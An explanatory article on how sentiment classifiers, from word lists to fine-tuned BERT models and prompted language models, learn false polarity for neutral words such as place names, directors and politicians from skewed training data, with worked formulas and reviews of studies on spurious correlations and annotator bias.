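# How Sentiment Classifiers Learn False Polarity from Skewed Training Data

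## How sentiment classifiers turn text into a score

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. Companies use them to sort customer reviews and social media posts, and researchers use them to measure the tone of news or company reports. The sentence "This film was filmed in France" expresses no opinion, so its correct label is neutral. The page for Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, a free classifier trained on film reviews, reports a probability of 0.89 that the sentence is positive. The probability falls to 0.08 when "Afghanistan" replaces "France".

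### What the classifier has to decide

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, define sentiment as the writer's positive or negative attitude towards some object, such as a film, a product or a candidate. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a linguistics blog post about the same DistilBERT model, adds that the score should reflect the feeling the writer meant to convey, not popular opinion of the thing mentioned. By that standard, Afghanistan's reputation should not affect the score of a sentence about where a crew shot a film.

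A full analysis would also identify who holds the opinion and what it concerns. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "John dislikes the camera of iPhone 7", where the holder is John and the target is the camera, not the phone as a whole. Most of the classifiers discussed here drop both and return a single polarity for the whole text: positive, negative or, in some systems, neutral. Many also return a probability, which is easily mistaken for a valence score from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). A value of 0.89 means that the positive label is likely, but the praise may still be mild.

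Some classifiers, including DistilBERT, have no neutral label. The closest DistilBERT can come to "neutral" is a probability near 0.5. When Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested two similar models for *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), they counted any probability between one third and two thirds as neutral. Both film sentences fall well outside that range.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a word list, or lexicon. People assign each word a fixed value, such as +1 for "excellent" and −1 for "awful", and the program adds up the values of the words it finds. Addition alone would score "not excellent" as positive, so many lists come with rules for negation and for intensifiers such as "very". *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (2020) describes a classifier of this sort. The design is attractive because anyone who doubts a score can look up each word and see what it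 contributed.

A second design takes its values from examples, called training data. Each example is a text with a label, which is the answer that a person judged correct. The program describes each text by its features, which are properties expressed as numbers, such as how often "awful" occurs. It multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, and training is the search for weights that reproduce the labels as closely as possible.

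Jurafsky and Martin work through a film review with six features. The review contains three words from a list of positive words and two from a list of negative ones. It contains the word "no", three pronouns such as "I" and "you", and no exclamation mark, and the logarithm of its length is 4.19. The weights are 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7, and the program adds a constant of 0.1:

z = (2.5 × 3) − (5.0 × 2) − (1.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) + (2.0 × 0) + (0.7 × 4.19) + 0.1 = 0.83

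The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) then converts the sum, z, into a probability between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.70, so the label is positive. Suppose the review also mentions Afghanistan, and training has given that word a weight of −2. The sum drops to −1.17 and the probability to 0.24, so the label becomes negative even though the reviewer's opinion of the film is the same. The classifier adds each weight in the same way, whether it reflects the meaning of a word or an accident of the training data.

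Training can easily produce accidental weights. In another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, all weights start at zero, and the program trains on one positive review containing three positive words and two negative ones. The first correction raises the weight for positive words to 0.15. It also raises the weight for negative words to 0.10, because they also appeared in a review labeled positive. Only further reviews can undo this, and a rare word may not appear in many.

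Later designs replace each word with a word vector, a list of numbers that a program has learned from the words that appear around it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. The classifier learns weights for those numbers, so what it learns about "excellent" carries over to "superb", even if "superb" never occurs in the labelled texts. What it learns also carries over to names and nationalities, so a restaurant review can get a lower score because it contains the word "Mexican".

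Some sentiment classifiers are fine-tuned language models. A developer starts with a network such as BERT, which has already learned to predict missing words from a large body of text, and continues training it on labelled examples. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained on labelled film reviews in three passes. These networks compute each word's vector from the words around it, so "fine" can have different vectors in "a fine film" and "a parking fine". In principle, this lets the network use context. In 2020, Poria and colleagues thought it was unclear whether these models learn how the parts of a sentence combine into an opinion or only pick up surface patterns.

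The fourth design needs no labelled sentiment data from its user. The user instructs a general language model, of the kind behind chatbots, to classify a text as positive, neutral or negative, and the model writes out a label. Any links it has between words and approval come from its general training. The model can also fail to give a label. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) tested several models on 1,274 Turkish shopping reviews, and one of them produced long reasoning but no final label for 148.

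### Which of them are in use

All four methods are still in use as of 2026. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) counts the word lists VADER and LIWC among the widely used tools of computational social science. The weighted sum now appears mostly as a baseline that takes little compute, though Jurafsky and Martin (2026) still give it a chapter in *Speech and Language Processing*. It can be a respectable baseline. On the Turkish reviews, it labelled 79.6% correctly, more than any general model that answered every item.

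Fine-tuned sentiment models are widely used. The leading model in Cardiff NLP's *Sentiment Analysis*, a collection of models for social media text, was listed with 4.26 million downloads in March 2026. The DistilBERT model *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english* had 3.7 million downloads in a single month of 2023, according to Language Log, and Microsoft's cloud catalogue still offered it in May 2026. However, the trend is towards general models. Microsoft will retire its dedicated sentiment service on March 31, 2029, and advises customers to use the general models it hosts for new projects.

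Whether general models classify sentiment more accurately than specialised ones depends on the task. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, ran twelve classifiers on 2,264 sentences of financial news for which all the expert annotators had chosen the same label. Three word lists got between 54% and 64% right. About 61% of the sentences were neutral, so a program that answered "neutral" every time would have beaten two of the three. Four small general models, given an instruction, got between 73% and 92% right, and the best of them matched a specialised financial model that had not trained on these sentences. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, also reports mixed results from earlier comparisons. General models matched or beat fine-tuned ones on plain positive-or-negative labelling in some studies but did worse on more complex tasks.

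### Why a good test score hides the fault

Figures like these come from a test set, labelled texts that the developer keeps out of training and uses afterwards to count correct answers. Developers usually create one by splitting a single collection at random. Karakaş and Şimşek, for instance, trained on 80% of their reviews and tested on the other 20%. Such a test can show whether a program has merely memorised its examples, but not whether it has learned a false link between a word and a label, because a random split puts the same link into both parts.

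In a hypothetical example, a film site's reviews mention Afghanistan mostly in connection with war films that reviewers disliked. A test set of 1,000 reviews from that site contains 20 with the word, and 16 of those are negative. A classifier that marks all 20 as negative gets 16 right. The four errors lower its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, a drop that is easy to miss. The false link also helps it classify reviews that are otherwise hard to call, so removing the link may lower the test score. The damage appears only when the classifier is used on text from elsewhere, such as a travel forum or a news feed, where the word isn't associated with disliked films.

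The DistilBERT model that gives the Afghan film 0.08 is 91.3% accurate on labelled reviews that its developers held back from training. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that held-out data "contain the same biases as the training data". They tested two larger models trained on the same film reviews, BERT and RoBERTa, which were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate on held-out reviews. But when given short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian" and "That is a private aircraft", BERT rated 94.6% of them as positive or negative, and RoBERTa 81.8%.

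That comparison is a little unfair, since neither model had ever seen a neutral label. Commercial services that did offer one, tested in late 2019, did far better on the same sentences. Microsoft's failed none, Amazon's failed 4.8% and Google's failed 7.6%. The results on negation are harder to excuse. On the held-out film reviews that contained a negation, BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%. Yet on sentences built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT was wrong 84.8% of the time. RoBERTa was wrong only 7.2% of the time, so the weakness is avoidable, but the film reviews had shown a gap of less than three points between the two models. The three commercial services failed at least 90% of these sentences.

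Leaving neutral texts out of a test can also hide the fault. In the Turkish study, 288 of the 1,274 test reviews were neutral. A classifier's neutral error rate is the share of truly neutral texts that it labels positive or negative. This rate was 84% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model from 2024, and 39% for the best fine-tuned model. Llama labelled 70.1% of the neutral reviews positive. When Karakaş and Şimşek dropped the neutral reviews and scored the rest, Llama's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 86.8%, and a larger general model, Qwen3 32B, matched the best fine-tuned model at about 91%.

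Some of those errors are less clear-cut than assigning a polarity to "The company is Australian". Many neutral reviews in such data are really mixed, like one that advises buyers to take a larger size because the garment is tight and describes the quality as middling, and annotators might disagree about them too. Still, a test without neutral texts cannot detect when a classifier assigns them a false polarity.

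### Three forms of the fault

False polarity can enter a score through a noun, through an adjective or through the way the words combine.

The word "Afghanistan" expresses no opinion by itself, in film reviews or elsewhere, so a classifier that lowers a text's score for containing it has learned a false association. Ordinary nouns can cause the same error. In an example from Language Log's discussion of DistilBERT, the model scored a proposal to go out for barbecue as negative with a probability of 0.984.

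A stereotyped adjective is different because its usual association is real. Reviewers do tend to write "cheap" and "lazy" about films they dislike. *UNMASK* (2026), a study that extracts the cues a classifier relies on and writes them as simple rules, found that a classifier for short film reviews counted "worst", "cheap" or "lazy" as evidence of a negative review. This rule works for "a cheap, lazy sequel", but it would misfire on "The tickets are cheap on Tuesdays" and on a plot summary about a lazy detective, where the adjective describes a character rather than the film's quality.

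Grammar alone does not show which form one is looking at. Ribeiro and colleagues report that BERT always labeled sentences like "I am a black woman" negative when the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". Although these words are adjectives, they are also identity terms, words that mark a person as belonging to a social group, and they express no more opinion than "Afghanistan" does. BERT had to label each sentence either positive or negative, so the important result is that the label depended on the group.

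A context-blind program can misread a sentence because it scores the associations of the words without working out what the sentence asserts. "The machine does crush ice!" is praise for a kitchen appliance, but a word list that gives "crush" a value of −1 makes it a complaint. This can happen even when every entry in the list is reasonable, since "crush" is unpleasant in most of the places where people write it. A stereotyped adjective is arguably the same failure confined to one word.

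A single sentence can contain all of these errors. The cinema programme line "An old film from Afghanistan about a failed robbery starts at eight" expresses no opinion, but a classifier may lower its score for "Afghanistan", which is neutral, for "old", which often appears in complaints, and for "failed robbery", which describes the plot. Because the final score is one number, a reader can't tell from it which words caused the error, and each may need a different remedy. More balanced reviews of Afghan films might correct the score for "Afghanistan" but not for "failed robbery". The errors can also cancel out. If reviewers in the training data mostly used "old" with affection, the word's positive weight could pull the total back towards 0.5, and the sentence would be classified as neutral even though the classifier had misjudged the individual words.

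## How uneven training data gives a neutral word a polarity

A classifier learns a false polarity for a neutral word when the word appears more often in training texts with one label than with the other. This can happen even when the training set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, because a single word can still appear much more often in one group.

### A director's name in 25 reviews

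Suppose a film site supplies 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and one director's name appears in 20 of the positive reviews and 5 of the negative ones. A simple word-count classifier, of a kind called naive Bayes, gives each word the natural logarithm of the ratio between its two counts:

weight of the name = ln(20 / 5) = +1.39

A word that appears equally often under both labels has a weight of ln(1), or 0, and so has no effect. The word "dull" appears in 10 positive reviews and 30 negative ones, so its weight is ln(10 / 30), or −1.10.

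To score a new text, the program adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability, with the same formula as in Jurafsky and Martin's film review example. If all the other words have a weight of 0, "a dull film" gets −1.10, which is a probability of 0.25 that the text is positive. Adding "by" and the director's name raises the sum to −1.10 + 1.39 = +0.29. The probability rises to 0.57 and the label changes from negative to positive, although the writer still thinks the film is dull.

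A second negative word as strong as "dull" would bring the sum down to −0.81 and restore the negative label. The name therefore skews the result most in short texts and in neutral ones, which have no opinion words to offset it. A sentence that only names the film's director gets a 0.80 probability of being positive.

Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately. A classifier that adjusts all its weights together can do somewhat better. If most of the 20 positive reviews also contain "wonderful", that word can account for part of their labels, and the name gets a smaller weight. But this doesn't reliably remove the error. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained such a classifier on 10,662 sentences from film reviews, half of them positive. "Spielberg" and "animated" got large positive weights. "Seagal", the surname of an actor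 known for martial-arts films, got a more negative weight than "failure".

More complex classifiers can learn the same link. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), a classifier trained on film reviews represents "Spielberg" similarly to words of genuine praise.

### Skewed words in real collections

A delivery company's customers might write three complaints containing the word "express", such as "The express service is poor", and one compliment, "The express delivery is timely". Yang, Yao and colleagues (2020) use four sentences like these to illustrate the problem in *Mitigating sentimental bias via a polar attention mechanism*. If "express" had the same three-to-one skew in a large balanced collection, naive Bayes would give it a weight of −1.10, the same as "dull" above. It would then label the neutral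 sentence "This express company is called FedEx" negative.

Yang and colleagues counted skewed words in three collections of film reviews. Five annotators reviewed 18,616 words and identified 7,796 as clearly neutral, such as the names of people and cities. The researchers counted a neutral word as skewed if it appeared more than five times in the training texts and more than twice as often under one label as under the other. They found 403 such words in MR and 365 in SST-2, which both contain short extracts, and 1,276 in IMDB, which contains full-length reviews.

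Some of those words must have qualified by chance. A word that appears seven times, with either label equally likely each time, has a 45% chance of passing the two-to-one test. During training, a classifier learns from a chance imbalance in the same way as from a lasting pattern.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues wrote neutral sentences around a sample of the skewed words, such as "schaeffer is a director", and counted any probability between 0.35 and 0.65 as neutral. BERT, trained on the MR reviews, classified 88.2% of ordinary test reviews correctly, but it classified only 22.3% of the sentences built from skewed MR words as neutral. XLNet, another large pretrained network, was slightly more accurate on the reviews, at 89.3%, but classified only 9.6% of the sentences as neutral.

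Skewed words do not explain all of these low figures. None of the classifiers had a neutral label, and some networks give extreme probabilities for almost any text. The researchers did not include a second set of sentences built from neutral words with even counts, which would have separated the two causes. Better evidence comes from following a single sentence, "makoto shinkai is an anime director", through the training of a smaller network. Its score started close to neutral and became clearly positive during training. The scores for "anime" and "director" also rose, as did those for "is" and the full stop.

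Two networks trained on the same reviews may not pick up the same false link. In *COBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) examined a positive IMDB review of a film about the girl detective Nancy Drew, which begins "I really enjoyed this movie." They estimated how much each word contributed to each classifier's answer. BERT relied most on "Nancy", DistilBERT on "enjoyed", and RoBERTa on "succeeded". This is one review, and nobody swapped the name to see whether BERT's answer changed. Still, it suggests that a skewed count lets a network learn a false link but doesn't determine how heavily the network will rely on it.

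### Why more data from the same source does not help

Chance alone could produce the director's counts. Among neutral words that appear in 25 reviews, about one in 500 would appear in 20 or more positive ones by chance. Collecting more reviews would bring the ratio back towards one to one if the skew came from chance, but not if it came from the way people write, choose or label the texts.

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues describe that second situation with a simple sampling model. They begin with an ideal source in which every word appears equally often under both labels. They would require this even of "amazing", which is contentious, but the requirement is easy to accept for a director's name. A collector then builds a training set by drawing texts from the source. Whenever a text contains the name and has a negative label, the collector rejects it with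 probability r and draws another.

Take 200 texts that contain the name, 100 positive and 100 negative, and let r be 0.5. The collector keeps all the positive texts and about half of the negative ones, so 100 of the remaining 150 are positive, a share of 0.67. In general, the positive share is

p = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is one half when r = 0 and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. The director's 20 positive reviews out of 25, a share of 0.8, correspond to r = 0.75. The model applies even if nobody discards reviews, because the effect is the same when people who dislike the director's films tend not to review them. Gardner and colleagues offer rejection as an approximation of the result, not as a description of how collectors think.

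The naive Bayes weight follows directly. It is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which simplifies to −ln(1 − r). The number of texts does not appear in that expression, so a collection a hundred times larger has the same expected weight. What changes is how confidently a researcher can detect the skew. The usual test compares the observed share with one half:

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word, and z is the distance from an even split, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce. The results for r = 0.5 are as follows.

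| Texts containing the word | Expected positive share | Typical chance variation in the share | z | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.67 | ±0.086 | 1.8 | +0.69 |
| 300 | 0.67 | ±0.027 | 5.8 | +0.69 |
| 3,000 | 0.67 | ±0.009 | 18 | +0.69 |

The required z depends on how many words the researcher tests. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and wanted at most a 1% risk of any false alarm, which requires a z of about 5. A word with a share of 0.67 would fall below that threshold if it appeared in 30 texts and above it if it appeared in 300.

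The variation in the table is the square root of the variance of a proportion, for which the standard formula is p(1 − p) / n. The formula printed in *Competency Problems* appears to square p(1 − p) by mistake, which makes the variance too small. For r = 0.5, it gives 0.049 instead of 0.222. Both versions shrink as n grows, so the error does not affect the conclusion.

When Gardner and colleagues repeated the test on a random 24% of the SNLI training pairs, far fewer words crossed the threshold. The sample had the same expected skew as the full set, but there was less evidence with which to detect it. Finding fewer skewed words in a small dataset therefore doesn't show that the dataset is fairer.

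More data can even strengthen the false weight a classifier learns. Many word-count programs add 1 to every count so that rare words do not get extreme weights. A word that appears in two positive texts and one negative text then gets a weight of ln(3 / 2), or 0.41. With 200 and 100 texts, the weight is 0.69, because the added 1 hardly matters. Gardner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in neural networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each network single words and compared the 50 words most strongly linked to a label with the 50 least linked. In a network trained on SNLI, the most strongly linked words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least linked words did. In a network trained on about a hundredth as much data, the difference was 2 points. The two networks had different designs, so the amount of data may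 not be the whole explanation.

More reviews help if they come from a source with a different skew. Finding such a source requires some idea of how the original skew arose.

### What people choose to write about

Wang and Culotta say "Spielberg" gets a positive weight because many of his films got good reviews. The counts in the training data are accurate, and the link between his name and good reviews may hold for years. But it fails when he makes a bad film, and his name then raises the scores of negative reviews.

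Complaints produce the opposite skew. A customer whose parcel arrives on time has little reason to write about it, so texts about deliveries may be mostly negative even if most deliveries go well. "Express", "courier" and the name of the delivery company would then get negative weights. Identity terms can be affected in a similar way. Wang and Culotta give the example of classifiers that detect abusive comments, where the name of an ethnic group can become evidence of abuse because its members are often harassed. The classifier may then flag harmless comments about the group, including comments its members write.

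### How researchers collect and label the texts

Most posts on social media express little emotion, and paying people to label thousands of them is expensive. Researchers therefore often select texts that contain words from a list of emotional or abusive terms. This selection leaves out many of the texts from which the classifier would have learned that a word is neutral.

Suppose 1,000 posts mention "Monday", of which 900 are neutral, 60 negative and 40 positive. A keyword filter keeps all 100 posts that express an opinion but only 90 of the neutral ones, so neutral posts fall from 90% of the total to 47%. If the classifier has no neutral label, the developer drops those 90 too, leaving 60 negative posts and 40 positive ones in the training data. The word's weight is then ln(40 / 60), or −0.41, even though 90% of the original posts were neutral.

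One dataset that Wang and Culotta used consists of tweets that other researchers found by searching for terms from HateBase, a catalogue of abusive language. People then labelled each tweet as toxic or harmless. The labels may well be right, but the search missed friendly tweets about ethnic groups that contained none of the listed terms, so nobody labelled them.

Another shortcut is to take labels from star ratings. Wang and Culotta split Kindle book reviews into sentences and gave each sentence the rating of the whole review. They counted four and five stars as positive and one and two as negative, and dropped the three-star reviews. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes a similar procedure. Under such a rule, "The story begins in Mexico" becomes a positive example if it comes from a five-star review and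 a negative one if it comes from a one-star review.

Wang and Culotta checked 500 of their sentences by hand and found that 484 had the right label. But they had kept only sentences with a sentiment keyword, so we can learn little from the check about plain statements like the one about Mexico. The filter kept most plain statements out of the training data, which avoided many wrong labels but also removed neutral uses of "Mexico". In the sentences that remain, such as "a wonderful story set in Mexico", the place name still appears under a positive label that is right because of "wonderful".

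Full-length reviews have the same weakness, since one label covers every word, including those that describe the plot. The word "love", for example, can express an opinion or merely report a romance. Frees and Pollack (2025) report in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet* that IMDB reviews containing "love" are 18.4% more likely to be positive. After accounting for the rest of the review, they estimated the word's own contribution at 2.9%. In the reviews they sampled, "love" seldom referred to the film under review. It appeared in phrases such as "falls in love", in the title *Love Actually*, and in a negative review by someone who had loved an earlier film.

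The 2.9% estimate is uncertain. Frees and Pollack tested their method on reviews to which they had added an artificial word with a known effect. With the training scheme that produced the 2.9%, the estimates were off by 5 to 13 percentage points on average, more than the estimate itself. The method also compares each review with a version that has "love" placed in front of it, which is an unnatural place for the word. The true effect could be zero or several times larger than 2.9%. Still, the gap between 2.9% and 18.4% is wide enough to suggest that much of the original link comes from the other words that appear with "love".

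### The attitudes of annotators

Hand-labelling avoids using star ratings as labels, but annotators may judge a sentence partly by what they think of the person it mentions. Plisiecki and three colleagues looked for this bias in a Polish classifier that their own laboratory had built (preprint 2024, journal publication 2025).

The training texts came from the social media accounts of journalists, politicians, non-governmental organisations and ordinary users. The team selected 10,000 from about 1.25 million texts, using a word list to favour emotional ones. Twenty psychology students, with an average age of 24, rated the texts, with five students rating each one. The team asked them to rate the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction to it. On held-out texts, the classifier's valence scores correlated at 0.87 with the students' ratings. That is a strong result, but the same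 students had rated the held-out texts, so any attitude they shared would have counted as correct.

In *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) audited the classifier by giving it the names of 24 well-known politicians. A name alone is neutral, so all 24 should have scored about the same, but the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Politicians from Zjednoczona Prawica, the right-wing coalition then in government, tended to score lowest.

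The researchers next removed all 459 texts that mentioned any of the politicians, less than 6% of the training set, and retrained the classifier. The table shows each group's average lead over the governing coalition, adjusted for gender, when the classifier was given only names.

| Party or coalition | Lead with all texts | Lead after removing the 459 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Konfederacja (right to far right) | 6.15 | 2.69 |
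| Koalicja Obywatelska (centre) | 5.83 | 1.55 |
| Trzecia Droga (centre-right) | 5.73 | 3.70 |
| Nowa Lewica (left) | 3.03 | 0.76 |

Every lead shrank, so texts about these politicians were an important source of the skew. Some of the skew remained, possibly because the training set still contained texts about the twin brother of Jarosław Kaczyński, the best-known politician on the list. The brother was a former president.

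Party and gender together explained 66.5% of the variation in the original scores for names (p = 0.008), 52% when the names appeared in neutral sentences (p = 0.049), and 66.2% in political sentences (p = 0.018). Randomly reshuffling the politicians would rarely produce such a good fit. But these figures come from 22 politicians, because two of the 24 never appeared in the training texts, and only two of the politicians were women. Party alone explained 49% of the variation for names (p = 0.051).

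Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the annotators' own politics most likely caused the skew. They considered whether the classifier had picked up the politicians' general popularity, but public trust in each politician did not account for the party differences. The average rating of the texts that mentioned each politician did not account for them either, which the researchers take as evidence against the explanation that some politicians appeared in more negative texts.

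The second check is limited because those average ratings came from the same annotators, so they reflect both the tone of the texts and any prejudice in the labels. If prejudiced ratings had caused the skew, the averages should have predicted the classifier's scores, and they barely did. But with a median of 8.5 texts per politician, the averages may have been too noisy to show a relationship. Removing the 459 texts does not show whether the ratings caused the skew, because it removed the writers' words along with the annotators' ratings. A more direct test would keep the texts and have people with different politics rate them again.

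The annotators' own politics also fit the results only in part. *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a short anonymous questionnaire that 15 of the 20 annotators answered. All 15 agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they choose, but they were evenly divided on reducing income differences. Konfederacja had a larger lead than Nowa Lewica, although these answers might suggest the opposite order. The preprint suggests that the annotators may have disliked the government more than they favoured any ideology. The two parties' leads also have standard errors of about 3 points, so their order could be due to chance.

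Using more annotators solves only part of this problem. Gardner and colleagues point out that this tends to cancel out individual leanings but not those the whole group shares. For example, twenty psychology students in their twenties are likely to have quite a few leanings in common.

Changing the politician's name can move a single text's score by up to about 6 points out of 100, which is a modest effect. The error is more serious for a researcher who compares the tone of texts about different parties, because it shifts scores in the same direction in every text about the governing coalition and doesn't average out.

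In a follow-up, *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding*, Plisiecki (2026) tested a classifier trained on the same Polish collection. It receives only an emotional value for each word and the grammatical links between words, not the words themselves, so it cannot attach a rating to a particular surname. Party and gender explained just 7.7% of the variation in its scores for names. This would be expected if the original classifier had tied the skew to the names, but the new scores were also noisier and could still hide a party difference of a few points.

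## Which correlations between words and sentiment are spurious

The word "charming" could have the same skewed counts as the director's name in the earlier example, and naive Bayes would then give both the same weight. Most people would call the name's weight a mistake and the weight of "charming" correct, but the counts give no basis for that distinction. Researchers usually call this kind of mistake a "spurious correlation", but they disagree about what the term covers.

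Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 papers used the term "spurious correlation". Papers objected to a correlation because it fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%), or is one a person would not use (18%), and some gave more than one reason. Only 12 papers (4%) used the definition from statistics, in which a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. These reasons can conflict. The link between "Spielberg" and praise is irrelevant to what a reviewer thinks of a film, but it may hold on new data for years, and it does little harm.

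### The case against every single word

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that no word by itself should predict the label in a task that requires understanding language. By this standard, the link between "amazing" and praise is as spurious as the link between "Spielberg" and praise.

Context can change what any word contributes to a sentence's sentiment. "Amazing" can appear in "The film was far from amazing", in a metaphor, or in a sarcastic "Amazing, it broke on the first day". A competent reader works out the meaning of the whole sentence before judging it. A program that relies on the word alone has learned how often reviewers use "amazing" in praise, but not how words combine to express an opinion.

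Gardner and colleagues concede that the link is useful for classifying film reviews accurately. They call it a "red herring" only when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. So the dispute is partly about what the classifier is for. A cue that is right nine times out of ten is accurate enough for a shop sorting thousands of reviews, but not for a researcher testing whether a program understands language.

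It is also hard to limit the argument to single words. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' requirement. But a program can still get every answer right by memorising the pairs, and it may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If pairs must be balanced too, a program can learn nothing about sentiment from this set. The same is true of any collection in which every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, is equally common under each label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would be useful.

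Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that anyone should want to find it. Readers rely on default meanings when a text leaves things out. They assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a program without such defaults would have no best guess. But defaults can mislead. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model called the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for estimating each word's influence all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the top three words. This is only one sentence, and the model had no neutral label to choose, but it illustrates why they would like classifiers to be able to decline to answer.

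They defend defaults except for stereotypes about social groups, which they see good reason to stop a model from learning at all.

### Pizza, sushi and the correct label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, answers Gardner and colleagues with a toy model. Every sentence in it has a target, a linking verb and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza was delicious". Reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi, and a number a, between −1 and 1, sets the strength of that tendency:

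- pizza with a positive opinion: (1 + a) / 4
- sushi with a negative opinion: (1 + a) / 4
- pizza with a negative opinion: (1 − a) / 4
- sushi with a positive opinion: (1 − a) / 4

The chance that a sentence about pizza is positive is the first probability divided by the sum of the two that involve pizza:

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + a) / 2

With a = 0.6, the share is 0.8, the same as for the director's name, so naive Bayes would give "pizza" the same weight. In the toy model, however, only the linking verb and the adjective determine the correct label, so "The pizza was delicious" and "The sushi was delicious" are both positive whatever the value of a.

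"Delicious" also predicts the label, but it does so because it helps determine the label. Suppose the collection has 1,000 sentences, half of them positive, and one sentence in ten under each label uses "wasn't". Let "delicious" stand for all favourable adjectives and "disappointing" for all unfavourable ones. The positive sentences are then 450 with "was delicious" and 50 with "wasn't disappointing", and the negative ones are 450 with "was disappointing" and 50 with "wasn't delicious".

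| Word | Positive sentences | Negative sentences | Share positive | Can changing the word alter the correct label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 400 | 100 | 0.8 | No |
| delicious | 450 | 50 | 0.9 | Yes |
| wasn't | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | Yes |

"Wasn't" appears equally often in positive and negative examples, although replacing it with "was" always reverses the opinion. "Pizza" has skewed counts but doesn't affect the opinion. A researcher who looked only for skewed counts would therefore flag both "pizza" and "delicious" and miss "wasn't".

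Every word would have even counts only in a very unusual collection. For "pizza", a must be 0. For "wasn't", positive and negative sentences must use the word equally often. For "delicious", the share of positive sentences with "wasn't" and the share of negative sentences with "wasn't" must add up to one. All three conditions hold only if half of the sentences under each label contain "wasn't", which would make "The pizza wasn't disappointing" as common a form of praise as "The pizza was delicious". People don't write that way, and a realistic grammar would add many more conditions. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will predict the label to some degree. Skewed counts are therefore a reason to examine a word more closely, but not proof that its link to the label is spurious.

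His alternative is to ask whether the correct label would stay the same if the word changed. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn that idea into a requirement for classifiers. Let z be a feature that should not matter, such as the type of cuisine, and let X(z) be the text as it would read with that feature set to z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if, for any two values z and z′,

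f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

In one example, a tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and expects the same score. Running the classifier on both phrases shows whether the scores match, but a person has to use their knowledge of the language to judge whether the correct label stays the same. The classifier is wrong when the correct label stays the same but the score changes.

Eisenstein also gives a practical reason to treat "pizza" and "amazing" differently. How often people praise a food varies from place to place, while word meanings are fairly stable. It is much easier to imagine a forum where reviewers dislike pizza, so that "pizza" is associated with negative reviews, than one where reviewers use "amazing" as an insult.

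This doesn't fully answer Gardner and colleagues. If "wasn't" appeared in 40% of the toy sentences instead of 10%, the share of "delicious" sentences that are positive would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. A classifier that relied on the adjective alone would also fail on those sentences. But it would need to learn how "wasn't" changes the meaning of "delicious", while a classifier that relied on "pizza" would need to learn to ignore the word.

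### Words that are needed but not sufficient

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) base a classification on this difference. They define two probabilities for a word and a label, such as the word "not" and the label "negative".

The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label of a negative text containing "not" changes when "not" is replaced with another word that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the correct label of a non-negative text without "not" becomes negative when "not" is inserted.

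A director's name has probabilities of necessity and sufficiency close to zero, so Joshi and colleagues call it irrelevant. "Not" has a high probability of necessity, because removing it turns "The film is not good" into praise. They regard it as insufficient, since the label also depends on what "not" applies to. They define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they admit that nearly every word is somewhat spurious by this definition. By this definition their view is close to that of Gardner and colleagues, but Joshi and colleagues conclude that a classifier should ignore the director's name and has to use "not".

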